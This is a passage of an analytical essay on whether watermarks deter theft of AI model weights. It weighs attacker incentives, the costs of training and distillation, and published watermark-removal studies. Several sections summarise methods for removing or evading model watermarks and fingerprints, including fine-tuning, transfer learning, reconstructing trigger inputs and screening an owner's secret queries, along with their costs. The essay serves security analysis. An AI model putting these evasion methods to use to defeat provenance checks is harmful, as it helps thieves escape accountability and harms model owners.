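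F also has a limit, so demanding an enormous penalty may not make up for a tiny chance of catching a thief. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2011), in *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory*, list bankruptcy among the reasons. A company that has paid its profits out to shareholders and kept only 10 can't lose more than 10, whatever a court awards. Unless its owners are personally liable, pF stays below the required 20 even if the company is certain to be caught.

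Dhami and al-Nowaihi mainly question expected utility itself, which experiments have contradicted for decades. Their earlier work on tax evasion found that the theory's predictions were wrong by a factor of up to 100. Yet they also prove that Becker's central result, that a severe penalty with a low probability is the cheapest way to deter crime, still holds under two leading alternative theories. The rule for watermarks probably gets the direction of each effect right, but a thief whose gains are close to the threshold may or may not attack.

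### What the thief knows

Like Becker's approach, the rule does not assume that the thief has perfect knowledge, provided that V, C, p, r and F stand for the thief's own estimates. This makes the rule harder to apply. If removal costs 25 but a thief expects it to cost 1, the thief will still steal the model. The owner may then catch the thief, but the watermark will not have prevented the theft.

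A model watermark is hidden, so the thief often can't tell whether a particular model has one. Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, analysed the same problem for houses. A burglar who sees bars on the windows may go elsewhere, but he learns of a safe inside only after breaking in, so one household's safe does not reduce its own risk of a break-in. In Shavell's model, though, burglars know from experience how common safes are, so safes in every house reduce burglary everywhere by making it less profitable.

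In the example, suppose the thief believes that one model in three carries a watermark and that using an unmarked one carries no risk. The expected penalty for using a copy without checking it is then 3 instead of 9. If removal costs 5, a thief who knows the model is marked will remove the watermark, but one who only suspects it will not. The uncertain thief may therefore be easier to catch, but also has more reason to steal. An owner who wants deterrence should therefore announce that its models are marked, while keeping the mark itself secret.

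Lojack, a radio transmitter hidden in a car to help the police find it after a theft, provides evidence that hidden protection can deter thieves. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) summarises a study by Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt, *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*. The police recovered 95% of stolen cars that had the device, compared with about 60% of all stolen cars. Installing it did not make that car less likely to be stolen, because thieves could not tell which cars had it. But every three devices in a central city were associated with one fewer car theft a year. The car's owner or insurer received less than a tenth of the total benefit.

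Lojack is probably the closest real-world parallel to a hidden watermark, though deterrence may not explain all of its effect. It also led to more arrests, and in Los Angeles it helped the police break up 53 workshops that dismantled stolen cars. Car thieves also steal often enough to learn how common the device is, while someone who steals only one model can't learn from experience how common watermarks are.

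In *Understanding and influencing attackers' decisions*, Cremonini and Nizovtsev (2006) modeled computer attacks and found that a security measure protects its owner more when attackers can see how secure each target is and switch between targets. In the rule, switching is part of B, since the best alternative to stealing one company's model may be to steal another's. A company that announces its watermark may therefore protect itself at a competitor's expense.

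### Several attackers and several decisions

The rule covers one thief, but an owner may face many, each with a different V, B and C. The condition has to hold for everyone who could obtain a copy. With C and pF at 5, the example's watermark deters the thief who has a lawful alternative worth 45. It does not deter a competitor who is barred from using the open model and whose best alternative is still to train a model at a cost of 20, because that competitor would gain 45 from the theft and only 30 from training.

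Thieves may also make many attempts. Schechter and Smith think comparing loot directly with cost to break suits insiders, who typically commit one crime against one target. Outsiders can spread the cost of discovering an attack over several thefts, which lowers C for each. But *Where Do All the Attacks Go* (2011) argues that large-scale attacks have to be profitable on average, not just in some cases. Guessing a dog's name may occasionally open a bank account, but finding the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. If a thief has to attack ten companies to obtain one model, S is the cost of all ten attempts.

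A thief also decides how to use the copy. Suppose C is 20 and the owner raises F to 100. Selling public access to the marked model now yields 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 20, less than the 30 from training. Using the model only inside the thief's own company might bring in 35, with a 2% chance that the owner finds out. That yields 35 − 0.02 × 100 = 33, still more than training. Each way of using the model has its own V and p, so the owner has to check the condition separately for each.

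Finally, a thief may have to decide more than once whether to pay for removal. Suppose a thief faces an expected penalty of 9 and expects removal to cost 8. The thief spends the 8, finds the mark still there, and learns that another 8 would finish the job. The first 8 can't be recovered, so the thief compares paying 8 more with facing the penalty of 9, and pays. The total is 16, although the thief would not have agreed to pay more than 9 at the outset. If an owner learns how much a thief spent on removal, that total is therefore not a reliable measure of how much the thief was willing to pay.

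## Checking the attacker's motives and alternatives

The decision rule depends on values that vary a great deal between attackers. A company that sells public access to a stolen model risks a lawsuit, while an intelligence agency that runs the model in a closed building faces little such risk. A watermark can deter the company without affecting the agency's decision, so an owner who says that a watermark deters theft should specify which attackers it deters.

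### Classes of attacker

Schechter and Smith classify attackers mainly by what they want and what access they have. Outside thieves want money. Some choose their victims carefully and rob them one at a time, while others automate the attack and hit many at once. Insiders start with access that an outsider would have to pay for. Competitors benefit from the victim's losses as well as from what they steal. Terrorists benefit from damage even if they steal nothing, and they probably believe they have less to lose if caught.

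The decision rule can cover all of these people if V includes the value they place on the damage. An owner can use market prices to estimate a thief's revenue, but not to estimate how much the damage is worth to someone acting out of spite.

RAND, a US research organisation, classifies attackers by what they are able to do. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, use five levels of "operational capacity" that first appeared in a 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights. Each level describes the most that an attacker can put into a single operation:

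| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security skill | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
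| OC5 | 1,000 leading specialists | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

These budgets are for breaking in and taking the weights, so they are a better guide to S, the cost of the theft, than to the cost of removal. Ten expert hackers may know nothing about training neural networks. RAND acknowledges that a single scale simplifies differences in funding, skill, staff and access. This is clearest at OC3, which groups a criminal organization that has $1 million and no access with an employee who has good access and very little money. RAND also warns in its 2024 report that a state that already has the tools and staff pays much less for one more attack than it would starting from scratch. An owner who uses the full price for S will therefore overestimate the model's safety.

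A limited budget can also stop an attacker who would otherwise profit. Even if the cleaned model would earn $50 million, the OC3 criminal group can't pay $5 million to remove the watermark unless someone lends it the money or buys a share. The decision rule has no budget limit, so the analyst has to check separately that the attacker can afford each option.

### How the terms change from one attacker to another

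The figures below continue the earlier invented example with the stronger watermark. In millions of dollars, V = 50, T = 20, C = 20 and the expected penalty for keeping the mark is 9. Unless stated otherwise, the thief already has the copy.

A reseller sells copies of the model, or paid access to it. Finding customers makes p relatively high, and Schechter and Smith point out that a thief takes on more risk with every transaction. If the reseller can't train a model and has no other business, B is 0. Both C and pF would then have to reach 50, so this watermark falls far short. The mark may also lower the resale price, because a customer who expects a penalty of 9 for running a marked copy will pay 9 less for it than for a clean one. A reseller who faces little risk of punishment might therefore still pay to remove the mark and get a better price.

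A competitor usually has data, staff and a model of its own. If that model already earns 45, the stolen one adds only 5, and an expected penalty of 9 is enough to deter the theft. But if the harm to the owner's business is worth another 10 to the competitor, the gain rises to 15 and the theft is profitable again. A competitor may instead want the weights only to study them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the methods that went into a model. If the competitor uses those methods to train a new network, that network won't contain the owner's mark.

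S is low for an insider, but the insider's knowledge is a larger problem for a watermark. An employee who has seen the secret queries can remove the mark far more cheaply than an outsider, and one who can copy the weights from before the owner added the mark has nothing to remove. Christ and colleagues' proof, for example, doesn't cover the second case because it assumes that the attacker doesn't know the original model. C may therefore be close to 0 for an employee even when it is 20 for everyone else. But few employees have the servers and customers to earn 50 from a model, so V is more likely to be what a reseller or competitor would pay for it.

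Owners can also raise p for insiders in particular by putting a unique mark in each copy of the model. Boenisch distinguishes such marks from a common mark, which is the same in every copy. An owner can recognize a stolen model from a common mark, but needs a unique mark to learn whose copy it was. Unique marks matter more to an employee or business partner who received a marked copy than to an outside hacker, because the mark in a copy the hacker steals identifies the person it was issued to.

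Watermarks are weakest against a state that uses the model in secret, because the owner cannot test for the mark on a closed government network. Boenisch makes the same point about any secret deployment without outside contact, where the theft may well never come to light. If p is 0.1%, the expected penalty for keeping the mark is 0.03, and the state gains 49.97 by using the copy as it is. Raising the cost of removal from 20 to 200 would not affect the state's decision, because it already has no reason to remove the mark.

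A larger penalty is not a realistic remedy. If the state could train an equally good model for 20, F would have to be 20,000, or $20 billion, to make up for such a small chance of punishment. Courts can rarely impose such a penalty on a foreign government. Even for ordinary thieves, Schechter and Smith thought lawmakers' real challenge was overcoming problems of international jurisdiction so that F is not zero. The owner is left with S and B, and so has to prevent the theft itself.

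Someone who leaks a model for publicity doesn't need to run it or earn money from it, and removing the watermark could defeat the purpose. Anyone can upload a file and call it a company's secret model, but if the company finds its watermark in the file and complains, it confirms that the leak is genuine. A watermark shared by every copy doesn't identify an anonymous leaker, so only one unique to the leaker's copy gives them a reason to remove it. People who then download the model decide separately how to use it.

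Researchers who remove watermarks for recognition seldom steal anything. *REFIT* removed marks from networks trained and marked for the study, and released the code. The work brought a publication and no penalty. A high removal cost may even attract researchers, since breaking a mark with a reputation for strength is a more impressive result. The decision rule is therefore of little use in predicting whether researchers will attack a watermark, and an owner should assume that they will.

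Payment for lawful work can raise B for a skilled person who might otherwise steal. 0DIN pays for reports of flaws in AI systems, and its price list, *Program Scope*, includes $15,000 for extracting a model's weights. This might satisfy a hobbyist at OC1, whose whole budget is $1,000, but it will not dissuade anyone who can earn 50 million from the model.

### Attackers who lack data, and attackers who lack something else

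Before *REFIT*, most tests of removing watermarks by further training gave the attacker as much data as the owner had. An attacker with that much data could train a comparable model, and so has less reason to steal one. *REFIT* therefore tested attackers with much less data than the owner.

The attack trained the model further, without any knowledge of the mark. With a large labelled dataset, it removed the marks without reducing accuracy. With only 20% of the training pictures from CIFAR-100, a standard collection with 100 classes, the basic version could lower accuracy by 5%. An improved version needed far fewer labelled pictures to keep the model accurate, partly because it also used unlabelled pictures from other sources, which are much cheaper to collect and did not have to resemble the owner's data closely.

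Whether a test should limit the attacker's data depends on the result. A successful attack is more worrying the less data it needs, because more people could carry it out and they have more reason to. A watermark's survival is more convincing the more data the attacker had. A mark that withstands an attacker with all the owner's data will presumably withstand one with a fifth of it, but the reverse doesn't follow. An owner who wants to claim that a mark is robust therefore has to test it against an attacker with plenty of data.

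A shortage of data raises C, because the cleaned model is less accurate, and lowers B, because a model trained from scratch on the same data is also worse. A test with limited data should therefore report the accuracy of both models. In a hypothetical case where removal with 20% of the data leaves a model 5% worse than the original, but training from scratch on that 20% gives one that is 30% worse, the thief still has a strong reason to steal.

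*REFIT* assumes that the attacker has enough computing power, which isn't always true. *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons why a model is valuable: large amounts of data for a particular field can be hard to get, labelling them takes time, and training takes a lot of computing power. Attackers can also be limited by skill and time, as RAND's levels show. An attacker may lack only one of these resources. For example, a group of hospitals may have millions of scans but no large computers, and a cloud company may have spare processors but no scans. China's AI companies have talented staff but too few chips. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026) puts the United States' AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's.

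This is a problem for the retraining standard, because C and T are totals. Suppose training the model costs 12 for data and 8 for computing, while removing the watermark costs 20 for computing and nothing for data. C and T are both 20, so the watermark meets the standard. But a company with plenty of processors and no way to get the data can't train the model at any price. If it has no other alternative, it gains 30 by stealing the model and removing the watermark.

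A watermark can stop everyone who is unable to train an equally good model only if removing it takes at least as much of *each* resource (data, computing, skill and time) as training does. Otherwise, someone who lacks only the data for training, for example, might still have enough to remove the mark. *REFIT*'s results suggest that removing the marks it tested takes less data than training. Removal also takes somewhat less skill, since an attacker can download the code.

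Delay also makes the alternatives to theft less valuable. A company that could train an equally good model in six months would earn nothing from it until then, when customers may want something better, while a thief can start selling at once. In the decision rule, this delay lowers B by the lost revenue, even if training costs no more than removing the watermark.

### What the alternatives cost

To find B, the analyst has to estimate what each alternative would cost this particular attacker: training a model, buying a licence, using a free model or copying the owner's model through queries. Each estimate should include any expected penalty.

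Published figures for the cost of training a model differ widely. Semafor's *Why Jensen Huang was right to warn about China’s AI capabilities* (2025) cites a CNBC figure of $4.6 million for a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, said it spent $5.6 million on computing for its best-known model. Persuasion's *How DeepSeek Rewrote the Rules of AI* (2025) quotes an analyst at the investment research firm Bernstein who called this figure "categorically false" and said the infrastructure for such work typically costs hundreds of millions. The figures may differ partly because they count different things. A company that already has the computers, the staff and a working design pays only for the new training run, so the lower figures are closer to its T. A newcomer has to pay for the rest as well.

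T is also falling for any fixed level of ability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level about 60-fold each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites three estimates of only about three- or four-fold. If computing were the whole cost of training, a T of 20 would fall to about 7 within a year at the three-fold rate and to about 0.3 at the 60-fold rate. For anyone able to train, V − B can't exceed T, so the cost a watermark needs to impose falls just as quickly. These estimates differ too much to say how soon a particular model's watermark will stop mattering.

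**A licence.** Li and colleagues wanted breaking a watermark to cost more than "reasonable licensing costs", which may be a much easier standard to meet than the cost of retraining. If a licence for the same use costs 5, C and pF each need to be only 5. The owner sets the licence price and can lower both thresholds by charging less. Some owners won't sell to certain customers. Anthropic, for example, does not offer commercial access to its Claude models in China, so a company there has to consider other options.

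Instead of stealing a model, an attacker can download one for free, because many developers publish their models' weights. According to 80,000 Hours, China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, and most of the Chinese companies release their best models openly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card a year or less behind the leading ones. Someone who steals a leading model on the day of its release therefore gains a lead of about six and a half months over a free one. If the lead is worth 2 a month, V − B is 13, well below the 20 that the retraining standard would require.

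The average gap can mislead, though, because a thief may need the model for something that free models do badly. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reports that the leading American model scored 65 and the leading Chinese one 47 on an index that combines many tests. It says the Chinese models do especially poorly in areas such as cybersecurity. A company that wants to summarise emails may not notice the difference, but a criminal who wants a model for hacking may find the free ones a poor substitute.

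Some thieves only want a model's answers, and these are becoming very cheap to buy. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004. Ten million answers would have cost $3 million at the first price and $4,000 at the second. The cost falls about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, and less than five-fold a year two years later. These figures show B rising for anyone who would steal a model only to use it privately, but they don't show how fast T is falling, because Roodman and Bye measured the price of running models, not of training them.

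Extraction, or distillation, means training a new model on another model's answers. If the attacker queries the owner's paid service, extraction is an alternative to stealing the weights and belongs in B. If the attacker has already stolen the weights and queries that copy, extraction is a way to remove the watermark, and its cost belongs in C.

Li and colleagues studied extraction from a copy that the attacker already holds. Their model recognised German traffic signs, and the attacker had 5,000 of the roughly 39,000 training pictures. Training the new model took about 13% less time than training from scratch on all the data. But the attacker first had to generate suitable pictures to use as queries, which took much longer than the training. Reaching 95% accuracy, close to the original's 96.1%, took about 9.5 times as long in total as training from scratch.

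Ordinary pictures from elsewhere were poor substitutes for pictures of traffic signs. With 100,000 unlabelled pictures from ImageNet, a large general collection, the new model reached 94.0%. With the same number of pictures of faces, it reached 78.7%, and with random images only 8.0%.

Li and colleagues concluded that extraction offers little benefit compared with training. That is true for someone who has the full set of labelled pictures, but an attacker with 5,000 of them can't train on 39,000. For that attacker, extraction may still be the cheapest way to get an accurate model even though it takes 9.5 times as long, particularly as a small traffic-sign network is quick to train. The result also dates from 2019 and depends on a slow method of generating pictures, so it is a poor guide to the cost of copying a language model today.

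Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes copying on a much larger scale. The company accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

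*So you want to steal a model?*, a blog post, estimates what all these exchanges would have cost at Anthropic's prices. It assumes 8,000 tokens per exchange, a figure it describes as probably too high, at $25 per million tokens. That comes to 20 cents an exchange and $3.2 million in total. At the same rate, MiniMax's share would be about $2.6 million and DeepSeek's about $30,000. These sums exclude training the new model, staff, and setting up thousands of false accounts. They are best seen as an extra training cost that a laboratory pays to improve its own model.

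A distilled copy is also unlikely to match the original. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found that distillation had spread from research into mainstream industrial use but can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips. It works best for preserving selected skills in a smaller model, and for a narrow task it can be very inexpensive. University of Virginia's *Efficient Scientific Summarization Through Frontier LLM Distillation* estimates that having Claude summarise 100,000 technical papers would cost about $2,000, and the researchers' distilled model runs on a single consumer graphics card, so someone who needs only summaries has almost no reason to steal a leading model.

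The expected penalty for copying a model through queries seems small, but it may be growing. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and LawAI quotes a White House official who called its legitimate use a "vital part" of creating open models. Persuasion reports that OpenAI has limited legal recourse against a company that trains on its models' answers. In July 2026, however, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese firms whose covert, industrial-scale distillation amounts to theft of intellectual property.

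Developers are also making copying harder, which lowers B and makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. Tom's Hardware reports that restrictions on distillation could widen the gap between Chinese and leading Western models to about nine months, from between three and six. If each month's lead over a free model is still worth 2, a nine-month gap raises V − B from 13 to 18. An owner who stops people from copying a model through queries would then need both a higher removal cost and a higher expected penalty to deter them from stealing it.

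## Estimating the cost to break

An owner who has worked out what a thief stands to gain also needs a figure for C, the cost of removal. The safest figure would be the watermark's cost to break, which is the cost of the cheapest removal method anyone could find. Researchers can't observe that method, so they can only attack a mark, record what they spent and see whether the mark survived.

### What successes and failures show

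A successful attack gives an upper bound on the cost to break a watermark. The true cost may be far less, because someone else may know a cheaper way. The cost to break is an average that includes failed attempts and the work of finding the method. Suppose a team removes a mark with an attack that costs $500 per attempt and works one time in four. If the attacker can tell when it has worked, the expected cost of running it is $2,000. If the team also spent $20,000 developing the attack, the bound rises to $22,000, although a thief who reads about the method afterwards pays only to run it.

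A failed attack doesn't establish a lower bound on the cost to break a watermark. If a team spends $50,000 without removing a mark, it learns that its own methods don't work, but someone else may still remove the mark for $5 with a different method. Repeated failures by skilled people suggest that a mark is fairly strong, but they don't show how much it would cost to break.

*Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) tests marks that consist of preset replies to secret queries. Further fine-tuning removed none of the marks. Two other attacks, which did not change the model's weights, suppressed 90 to 100% of the preset replies. An owner who tested only fine-tuning would not have found the attacks that worked.

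The estimate also depends on the tester's budget. *VertMark* (2026), which proposes a mark for language models specialised in one field, tests model extraction only on a medical model because the experiments take so much computing. The extracted model inherited the mark, and the owner's test scored above 70% after five passes through the training data. This is encouraging for the medical model, but a thief with more money could try other fields and many more variations.

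Guessing a password is one of the few attacks whose cost an analyst can calculate in advance. A random password of eight letters and digits has 62⁸, or about 218 trillion, possibilities. An attacker must try half of them on average, which costs about $109 if a dollar buys a trillion guesses (an invented price). A ninth character raises this to about $6,770. An analyst can't do this calculation for a watermark, because nobody has a list of all the ways to remove one. Even for passwords, the figure is a lower bound only on the cost of guessing, since a thief may find the password written down.

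### Paying people to attack

Schechter proposed estimating upper and lower bounds on the cost to break by paying outsiders to find flaws. To find an upper bound for a competitor's product, a firm offers a reward for the first working attack. If a tester accepts $5,000, a criminal could have bought the same attack for that amount, so the product's cost to break is at most $5,000. To find a lower bound for its own product, the firm pays for every separate flaw reported, repairs each one, and keeps the offer open until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another flaw for less than the reward would profit by reporting it, so once the reports stop, the cost to break should be at least as high as the reward.

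The firm can start with a low reward and raise it over time, so it doesn't have to guess the right amount at the outset. The tester with the lowest costs can't hold out for much more than those costs, because someone else would claim the reward first. Schechter's example of an early bounty came from the security company RSA, which offered up to $200,000 for breaking the keys used in its encryption system. He thought the reward had set a reassuring lower bound on the cost to break the system and might have helped it become an industry standard.

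I would treat that lower bound as approximate, since a $200,000 reward is worth less than $200,000 to someone who may not claim it first.

Suppose a tester would have to spend $60,000 to break a watermark and sees a one-in-four chance of beating the other contestants to a $200,000 prize. That makes the expected winnings $50,000, so the tester stays away. Reports would stop even though the cost to break was only $60,000. Testers also keep quiet if thieves will pay more than the reward for a working attack.

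For a watermark, the owner could publish a marked model and pay anyone who returns an equally accurate one that fails the owner's test. Once the reward exceeds T, contestants can win by training a new model, so the contest can't show that the cost to break is above T. Unlike a software vendor, who can send customers a corrected program, the owner can't strengthen the mark in a copy that a thief already holds, so the lower bound would apply only to models marked after the last repair. 0DIN's bounty for extracting a model's weights could help bound S, the cost of the theft, but not C.

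### Eleven watermarks for image classifiers

The main historical measurement of removal costs is the 2021 survey by Lukas and colleagues, who reimplemented eleven published watermarking schemes and attacked all of them. They used known removal attacks, some new attacks of their own, and techniques that nobody had yet tried against watermarks. Some attacks altered the input images, some altered the network, and some trained a new network on the stolen network's outputs. The tests used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes.

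An attack succeeded if the owner's test no longer found the mark and the network lost at most five percentage points of accuracy. Most of the original papers didn't say how to decide how much of a mark has to survive, so the researchers tested unmarked networks and set each threshold to give about a 5% chance of a false match. For Adi and colleagues' abstract images, the threshold on CIFAR-10 was about 15% of the preset labels. On ImageNet it was below 1%, so reproducing one preset label out of 100 counted as a match, and the attacker had to erase almost the whole mark. A court might well want stronger evidence, but requiring it would raise the threshold and make the mark easier to remove.

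None of the eleven schemes withstood every attack. On CIFAR-10, the best attacks reduced accuracy by less than one point. On ImageNet, they reduced it by at most two points for ten of the schemes and by three points for the eleventh, so the results didn't depend on the generous five-point limit.

Training the ImageNet network from scratch took about 100 hours on one graphics processor and cost $43, at $0.43 an hour. The most effective attack overall was transfer learning, which starts with a network already trained on other pictures and adapts it using the stolen network's answers. It took 23 hours, cost about $10, and removed nine of the eleven watermarks on ImageNet. Other attacks removed the remaining two, and combining transfer learning with another technique removed all eleven on both datasets. The $10 is therefore an upper bound on the cost of removing any of those nine watermarks,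 and a loose one for some of them. Watermarks hidden in the weights were the fastest to remove on ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 the quickest successful attacks on several schemes took negligible time.

Removal cost 23% as much as training, so the nine marks fell well short of the retraining standard. But the thief saved only $33, and few people would risk a lawsuit for that. At the same ratio, a thief would save $7.7 million on a model that cost $10 million to train. The ratio differed even between the two datasets, however. On CIFAR-10, where training took an hour, transfer learning took about 40% of that time and saved roughly 26 cents.

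The comparison also slightly overstates how much time the attack saves. The 100-hour run started from random weights, while transfer learning started from a free pretrained network. An honest developer with labelled pictures could start from the same network and would probably also need far fewer than 100 hours. Part of the 77-hour saving therefore came from the free network rather than the stolen one, which mainly supplied labels.

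The $10 doesn't include the cost of data. Attackers who modified the stolen network had a third of the training pictures, and those who trained a new one could use the whole set, but with the stolen network's labels instead of the true ones. Lukas and colleagues found that a successful attack on CIFAR-10 needed about 5,000 pictures with transfer learning and 20,000 when training a new network from random weights on the stolen one's answers. On ImageNet, both methods needed at least 500,000, or about 39% of the full set. The pictures also had to resemble the owner's. When a network was trained from scratch on pictures from another source, almost all the marks survived on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet the new network was too inaccurate to be useful.

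Lukas and colleagues concluded that the price of computing is "almost insignificant" and probably doesn't deter a motivated attacker. They also objected to security claims that assume an attacker with little computing power, because no theory guarantees that removal will be hard. Their conclusion about price is right for a network that costs $43 to train, but it doesn't follow for one that costs $43 million. At 23% of the training cost, removal would cost about $10 million, the whole budget of an attacker at RAND's OC4, the level of many foreign intelligence agencies.

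### Saving time and saving data

An earlier experiment produced both much lower and much higher ratios. In *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019) attacked watermarks made of preset wrong answers to secret pictures, including Adi and colleagues' abstract images. In one attack, the thief could only query the marked network and train a new one on its replies. In the other, the thief had the weights and altered them. Neither attack used labelled data or those pictures. The times below are in minutes, and MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

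| Collection | Mark | Training the marked network | Attack using queries only | Attack using the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logo | 3.5 | 3.6 | 0.59 |
| MNIST | Noise pattern | 2.6 | 4.1 | 0.77 |
| MNIST | Abstract images | 2.6 | 5 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Logo | 166 | 244 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise pattern | 178 | 208 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | Abstract images | 112 | 158 | 33 |
| CIFAR-100 | Abstract images | 203 | 177 | 10 |

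An attacker with the model's weights needed 5% of the training time to remove the abstract-image watermark on CIFAR-100, 29% on CIFAR-10 and 81% on MNIST. Since the ratio varied this much for the same kind of watermark, a ratio measured on one network is a poor guide to the ratio on another.

The attack that used only queries took longer than training in six of the seven cases, so those six watermarks meet the retraining standard against it if judged by running time alone. But Shafieinejad and colleagues pointed out that preparing and labelling the data can cost as much as training the network or more, and the thief avoids most of that work. They cited a survey in which data scientists reported spending around 80% of their time preparing and managing data. If labelling cost $1,000 and training $100, a thief who spent $147 on computing would still save $953.

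The cheaper attack, which used only queries, lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 3.7 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.2 points on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network still gave 20% of the abstract images their preset labels, so the watermark would have survived under the threshold of about 15% that Lukas and colleagues later used.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) cut the data requirement much further in *Neural Dehydration*. Their attack reconstructs approximate versions of the secret pictures from the network and trains the network to forget them. With 1,000 labelled pictures, 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set, it removed all ten black-box marks they tested. With 2,000 unlabelled pictures from a different collection, it removed nine. For the five marks that gave every secret picture the same label, it worked without any data.

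Their definition of success was looser than the five-point limit. A cleaned network had to keep 90% of its original accuracy, so one that began at 94% could fall to 84.6%. With 1,000 pictures, removing Adi and colleagues' mark reduced accuracy from 93.9% to 86.0%, and removing another reduced it from 94.0% to 88.5%. Both drops exceed five points, so under that limit the attack would have succeeded against eight marks instead of ten. C is higher for a thief who needs the last few points of accuracy.

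Lu and colleagues also ran five older attacks with the same 1,000 pictures. Under their own definition of success, eight of the ten marks survived all five. The owner of one of those eight marks could have accurately reported that it had withstood five published attacks, even though the sixth would have removed it.

### Language models

Recent papers on language models measure removal effort in training examples or training steps, which are hard to convert into money. In *MEraser*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) attacked three kinds of preset-reply mark in three models with about seven billion weights each. The models gave the preset reply to every secret query before the attack and to none afterwards. The attack needed 900 training examples and no knowledge of the secret queries.

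For comparison, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a marked Llama 2 model on 6,000 ordinary conversations. This erased one kind of mark completely and another almost completely but had no effect on the third. The targeted attack removed the third mark too, with less than a sixth as much data. But it raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 4.80 to 7.31. With the other two kinds of mark, perplexity fell, apparently because the marking itself had harmed the model.

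Zhang and colleagues assume that an attacker will spend less than 10% of the original training cost, which is a limit they set, not the measured cost of the attack. Developers train models of this size on enormous amounts of text, so an attack with 900 examples probably costs a very small fraction of even that 10%. On this evidence, the three kinds of mark fall far short of the retraining standard.

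*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports more resistance to fine-tuning for a text watermark trained into a model's weights. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on public text, the owner's test still recognised 60% of the texts from one marked model and 66% from another, compared with about 38% and 18% for two older methods. The new watermark's detection rate fell mostly in the first 500 steps and then levelled off, so further fine-tuning of the same kind might achieve little.

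Those percentages are for single texts, but an owner testing a suspect model can ask for many. The tests wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked texts, so the owner would expect about one false alarm in 100 texts from an unmarked model. A model with the weakest of the three marks would produce about 18 detections after 1,000 steps. If the results for different texts are roughly independent, that difference is enough to identify the model. The thief would need to do more work to avoid detection, and the paper's count of steps doesn't show how much.

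Thieves may also have cheap methods that nobody has tested for this purpose. Xu and colleagues note several ways to erase malicious hidden behaviour from language models, but don't classify them as removal attacks because too little evidence exists on whether they work against watermarks.

### Defeating the test and leaving the mark

A thief who sells a model's answers only has to keep the owner's test from finding the mark, which can stay in the weights. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) studied a thief who holds the weights, runs the model on a private server and controls its inputs and outputs. They attacked ten schemes for marking or identifying language models. For eight schemes, all of the owner's secret queries failed to identify the model. For the other two, 94% and 65% failed. The model remained useful to ordinary customers.

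The attacks worked because of how owners test for watermarks. Many schemes require an exact reply, so small changes to the output defeat them. Others use secret queries so unlike normal text that a server can recognise and reject them. A more lenient test, which only requires a keyword somewhere in the reply, resisted the simplest attack better, but stronger versions defeated it too.

Nasery and colleagues assume that the thief has no other model of the same quality. A thief who had one could use it to rephrase every answer, but would have little reason to steal another. The results therefore apply to thieves who have no good alternative and so have the most to gain from stealing.

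In the decision rule, C should be the cost of the cheapest way to lower the chance of punishment from p to r, whether or not the mark stays in the weights. In an invented example, with figures in millions of dollars, the penalty F is 30 and the expected penalty with the mark exposed is 9. Removing the mark completely costs 5. Screening the queries costs 0.5 but leaves a 5% chance of punishment, because a former employee might reveal the weights. The total for screening is 0.5 + 0.05 × 30 = 2, which is less than either alternative, so the thief screens. Making the mark four times as expensive to remove wouldn't change that choice.

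Screening has drawbacks for the thief. It may add a small cost to every query, while the thief pays for removal only once. At a hundredth of a cent per query, a billion queries would cost $100,000. Screening also doesn't help someone who sells copies of the weights, since each buyer receives the mark.

White-box tests have a similar weakness. Yan and colleagues added neurons that changed a network's structure without changing its answers, and the owner's test then failed for nine published schemes. The attack required no training, so its computing cost was tiny compared with T. An owner may be able to improve the test so that it first undoes such changes. The cost to break therefore depends on the test as well as the mark, and an owner can raise it even after the theft by improving the test.

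### Why a certified distance is not a cost

Some watermarks come with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that the owner's test will still find the mark if the weights have moved by less than a stated distance. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the weights. The guarantee covers every change within the limit, including changes no one has thought of, so it is stronger evidence than a list of failed attacks.

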